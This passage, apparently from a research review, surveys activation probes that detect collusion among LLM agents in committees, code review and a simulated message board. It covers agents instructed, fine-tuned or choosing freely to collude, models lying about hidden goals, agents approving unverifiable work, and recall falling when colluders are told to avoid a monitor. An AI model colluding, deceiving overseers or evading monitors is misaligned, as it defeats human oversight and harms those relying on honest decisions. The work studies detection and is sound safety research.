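Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe, the decision probe, to separate free choosers who joined from those who refused. Both groups had the same prompt, so the probe could not tell them apart by the presence of an instruction. On new scenarios it had an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, although its training data did not include the sentence about refusing. After they removed the instruction, it still had an AUROC of 0.73.

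The detector is not yet a practical monitor. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, its best version caught 45 per cent of committee attempts, and adding more examples of joiners did not help. Its worst false alarms were on honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement in general rather than collusion specifically.

Training probes on behaviour the model chose freely may still be the better approach. NARCBench's probes are trained only on instructed colluders. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told when it only had an incentive. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies detected the instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999, while a probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of about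 0.5, so they overlapped only partly. However, the experiment covered one model and no groups of agents, and another language model labelled the spontaneous lies.

A different way to remove the instruction is to train the goal into the model. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of their model on replies by colluders who had acted, after deleting the instruction from the examples, and a control copy on replies by honest coordinators. Both copies then took part in committees on ten new scenarios, and no prompt mentioned collusion. The copy with the implanted goal voted for the target 96 per cent of the time, and the control copy never did.

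The strongest probe, trained only on instructed agents, separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.93. On messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public, they still reached 0.99 and 0.89. When messages written after anyone had argued for it in private were also excluded, the strongest probe reached 0.97 but the decision probe only 0.67, with a confidence interval reaching down to 0.50. This last test used only 133 messages from agents with the implanted goal.

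The thresholds transferred less well than the rankings. At the threshold set on instructed agents, the strongest probe flagged every group with an implanted goal but also 21 per cent of groups with the control copy. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the colluding groups.

Fine-tuning may also have left a trace of the colluders' writing style, which a probe could detect instead of a goal. Evidence from single models makes a pure style effect somewhat less likely. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether they contained a knowing falsehood. They then compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal in otherwise matching transcripts, one lying and the other telling the truth. The best probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

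The two models had different weights, so a trace of training could again have helped the probes. But in another test, the probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, and a general trace of fine-tuning would not show which goal was real. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in such a setting, and they credit their own success to more varied data and more flexible probes. These results concern lying, which is only part of what a colluder might do.

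### Why no single comparison isolates the decision

A probe can use any difference between the groups in its training data. Mohsin and Rahman therefore list what varies in each of their comparisons.

| Comparison | What differs besides the decision |
|---|---|
| Colluders and ordinary honest agents | The instruction and the goal it supplies |
| Colluders and refusers | The sentence about refusing, and the goal |
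| Colluders and refusers after removal of the instruction | Only the messages they wrote |
| Free choosers who joined and free choosers who refused | Their messages, and whatever led them to choose differently |
| Agents with an implanted goal and agents with honest fine-tuning | The weights, the goal and any trace of the training texts |

Ideally, a researcher would randomly assign each agent's decision to collude and hold everything else fixed. But the decision results from the agent's prompt, weights and computation, so changing it requires changing at least one of these. Even when agents have the same prompt and choose freely, those that collude aren't a random sample, since more agents may join in scenarios with a more persuasive motive.

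Mohsin and Rahman also erased the strongest probe's direction from colluders' activations, which lowered the success rate from 41 to 26 per cent. Erasing a random direction instead gave a rate of 43 per cent. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, even when the change was large enough to garble their text. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it colludes, but adding it is not enough to cause collusion.

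They interpret the probes as detecting mainly an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused and, to a lesser extent, the decision to act. A detector of such goals would be useful where the operator can't see the instruction, for instance because an attacker hid it in a document. An operator who can read the agents' prompts would find the instruction by checking them.

### A live alarm

The same study uses the two scan statistics mentioned earlier to monitor the discussion as it happens, without being given the number of colluding agents. One is in effect Deception Split with every group size allowed, and the other adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the agents who look more like colluders than honest members. With the strongest probe's scores, the Deception Split version almost always identified exactly the right agents before the vote. On this benchmark, however, identifying the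 colluders mostly means identifying the agents who received the instruction.

The scans were no better at raising an alarm than Peak Suspicion, which uses the highest score. Before the vote, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, recall was 86 per cent for Peak Suspicion and 85 and 76 per cent for the scans. The live alarm with the best reported result used the highest score in the latest round. It detected 93 per cent of attempts, usually in the round when the instruction arrived, with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent.

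Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold from the scores of innocent episodes, so the false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for similar episodes. With new wordings, honest agents who had private instructions scored higher than expected, and the usual threshold no longer gave the guaranteed rate. When Mohsin and Rahman instead set the threshold on episodes with a wording that was not in the probe's training data, the actual rate was 1.0 per cent for a target of 1 per cent and 5.6 per cent for a target of 5 per cent.

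Moving to another task caused a similar problem. A probe trained on committees ranked code-review episodes almost perfectly (AUROC 0.994), but a threshold set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on committees flagged 2.5 per cent of innocent reviews. A probe trained on code review gave false alarms in 4.0 per cent of innocent committee episodes. An operator can correct this using only innocent episodes from the new task.

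### Agents who know about the monitor

Recall fell from 87 to 71 per cent when Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was examining their messages and activations. It fell to 55 per cent when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Honest agents' scores dropped too, so false alarms almost disappeared. Lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost recall, but this would be less effective if only the colluders knew about the monitor, because the operator could not then tell from honest agents' scores that the threshold had become too high.

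Other tests also suggest that the detectors' rankings are more robust than their thresholds. According to Rose and colleagues, Das and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on Core still ranked aware colluders fairly well, but recall at a fixed threshold could fall sharply. In Rose and colleagues' own small test, agents knew only that they were in an evaluation. Average AUROC over Transfer and Stego fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for four of the five group rules and rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for the fifth, Activation Alignment. None of these tests included agents trained to evade a probe.

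### Collusion without an instruction

In their October 2026 revision, Rose and colleagues applied their probes to agents that had not been instructed to collude. They used an environment designed by Shi and colleagues (2026), in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of their messages, so neither agent can send enough information for the other to check the work properly. Some agents approve the work anyway. In 48 runs, 229 of the 480 rounds contained at least one such approval.

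The detectors had learned from instructed committees and received no further training.

| Rule | AUROC | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 | Centralised fusion |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 | Correlation-based detection |
| Deception Split | 0.51 | Decision-level fusion |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 | Decision-level fusion |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 | Decision-level fusion |

All three rules that did no better than guessing depend entirely on the probe's scores. If the probe's direction mostly represents an instruction to collude, those scores carry little information when there is no instruction, and combining them cannot restore it. The two better rules use the full activation vectors, which may contain other evidence, as they apparently did in GPT-OSS-20B's card games.

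This is stronger evidence against one probe than against decision-level fusion. A probe trained on uninstructed collusion might produce useful local scores, which could change the ranking of the approaches. Group size is another complication, because Deception Split and Sorted Concatenation were designed for four agents and would need some adaptation to work on a pair.

It is also unclear whether these agents were colluding. Rose and colleagues say that the approvals may have been deliberate or may reflect poor judgement. A round counts as collusive even if only one agent approved unverifiable work, although their definition of collusion requires a group of at least two agents. If many of the approvals were careless mistakes, a detector that responded only to deliberate collusion should score close to 0.5.

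The 480 rounds also provide less information than 480 independent rounds would, because the ten rounds in each run involve the same two agents. In the extreme case, each run would count as a single observation, leaving 24 collusive and 24 honest observations. The margin of error would then be about 0.14 for Sorted Concatenation and 0.16 for Activation Alignment, and the Activation Alignment result would be compatible with guessing.

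Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on episodes released by Shi and colleagues, and its AUROC was 0.50. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because the agents in those episodes discussed their collusion openly. In Rose and colleagues' runs, the agents almost never mentioned it. The best monitor may therefore depend on how much the agents write down, even within one environment.

Rose and colleagues also simulated a message board like the one in the July incident, using the model GPT-OSS-120b. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, they found only four cases of an agent posting a solution for the others. Deception Split did best, with an AUROC of 0.74, followed by Activation Alignment with 0.71 and Sorted Concatenation with 0.65. The probe had been trained on a different model with longer activation vectors, so they cut the vectors to a common length, although the same position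 in the two models' vectors has no shared meaning. With four positive cases among about 150 runs, a given rule would reach an AUROC of 0.74 or higher by random guessing about one time in twenty.
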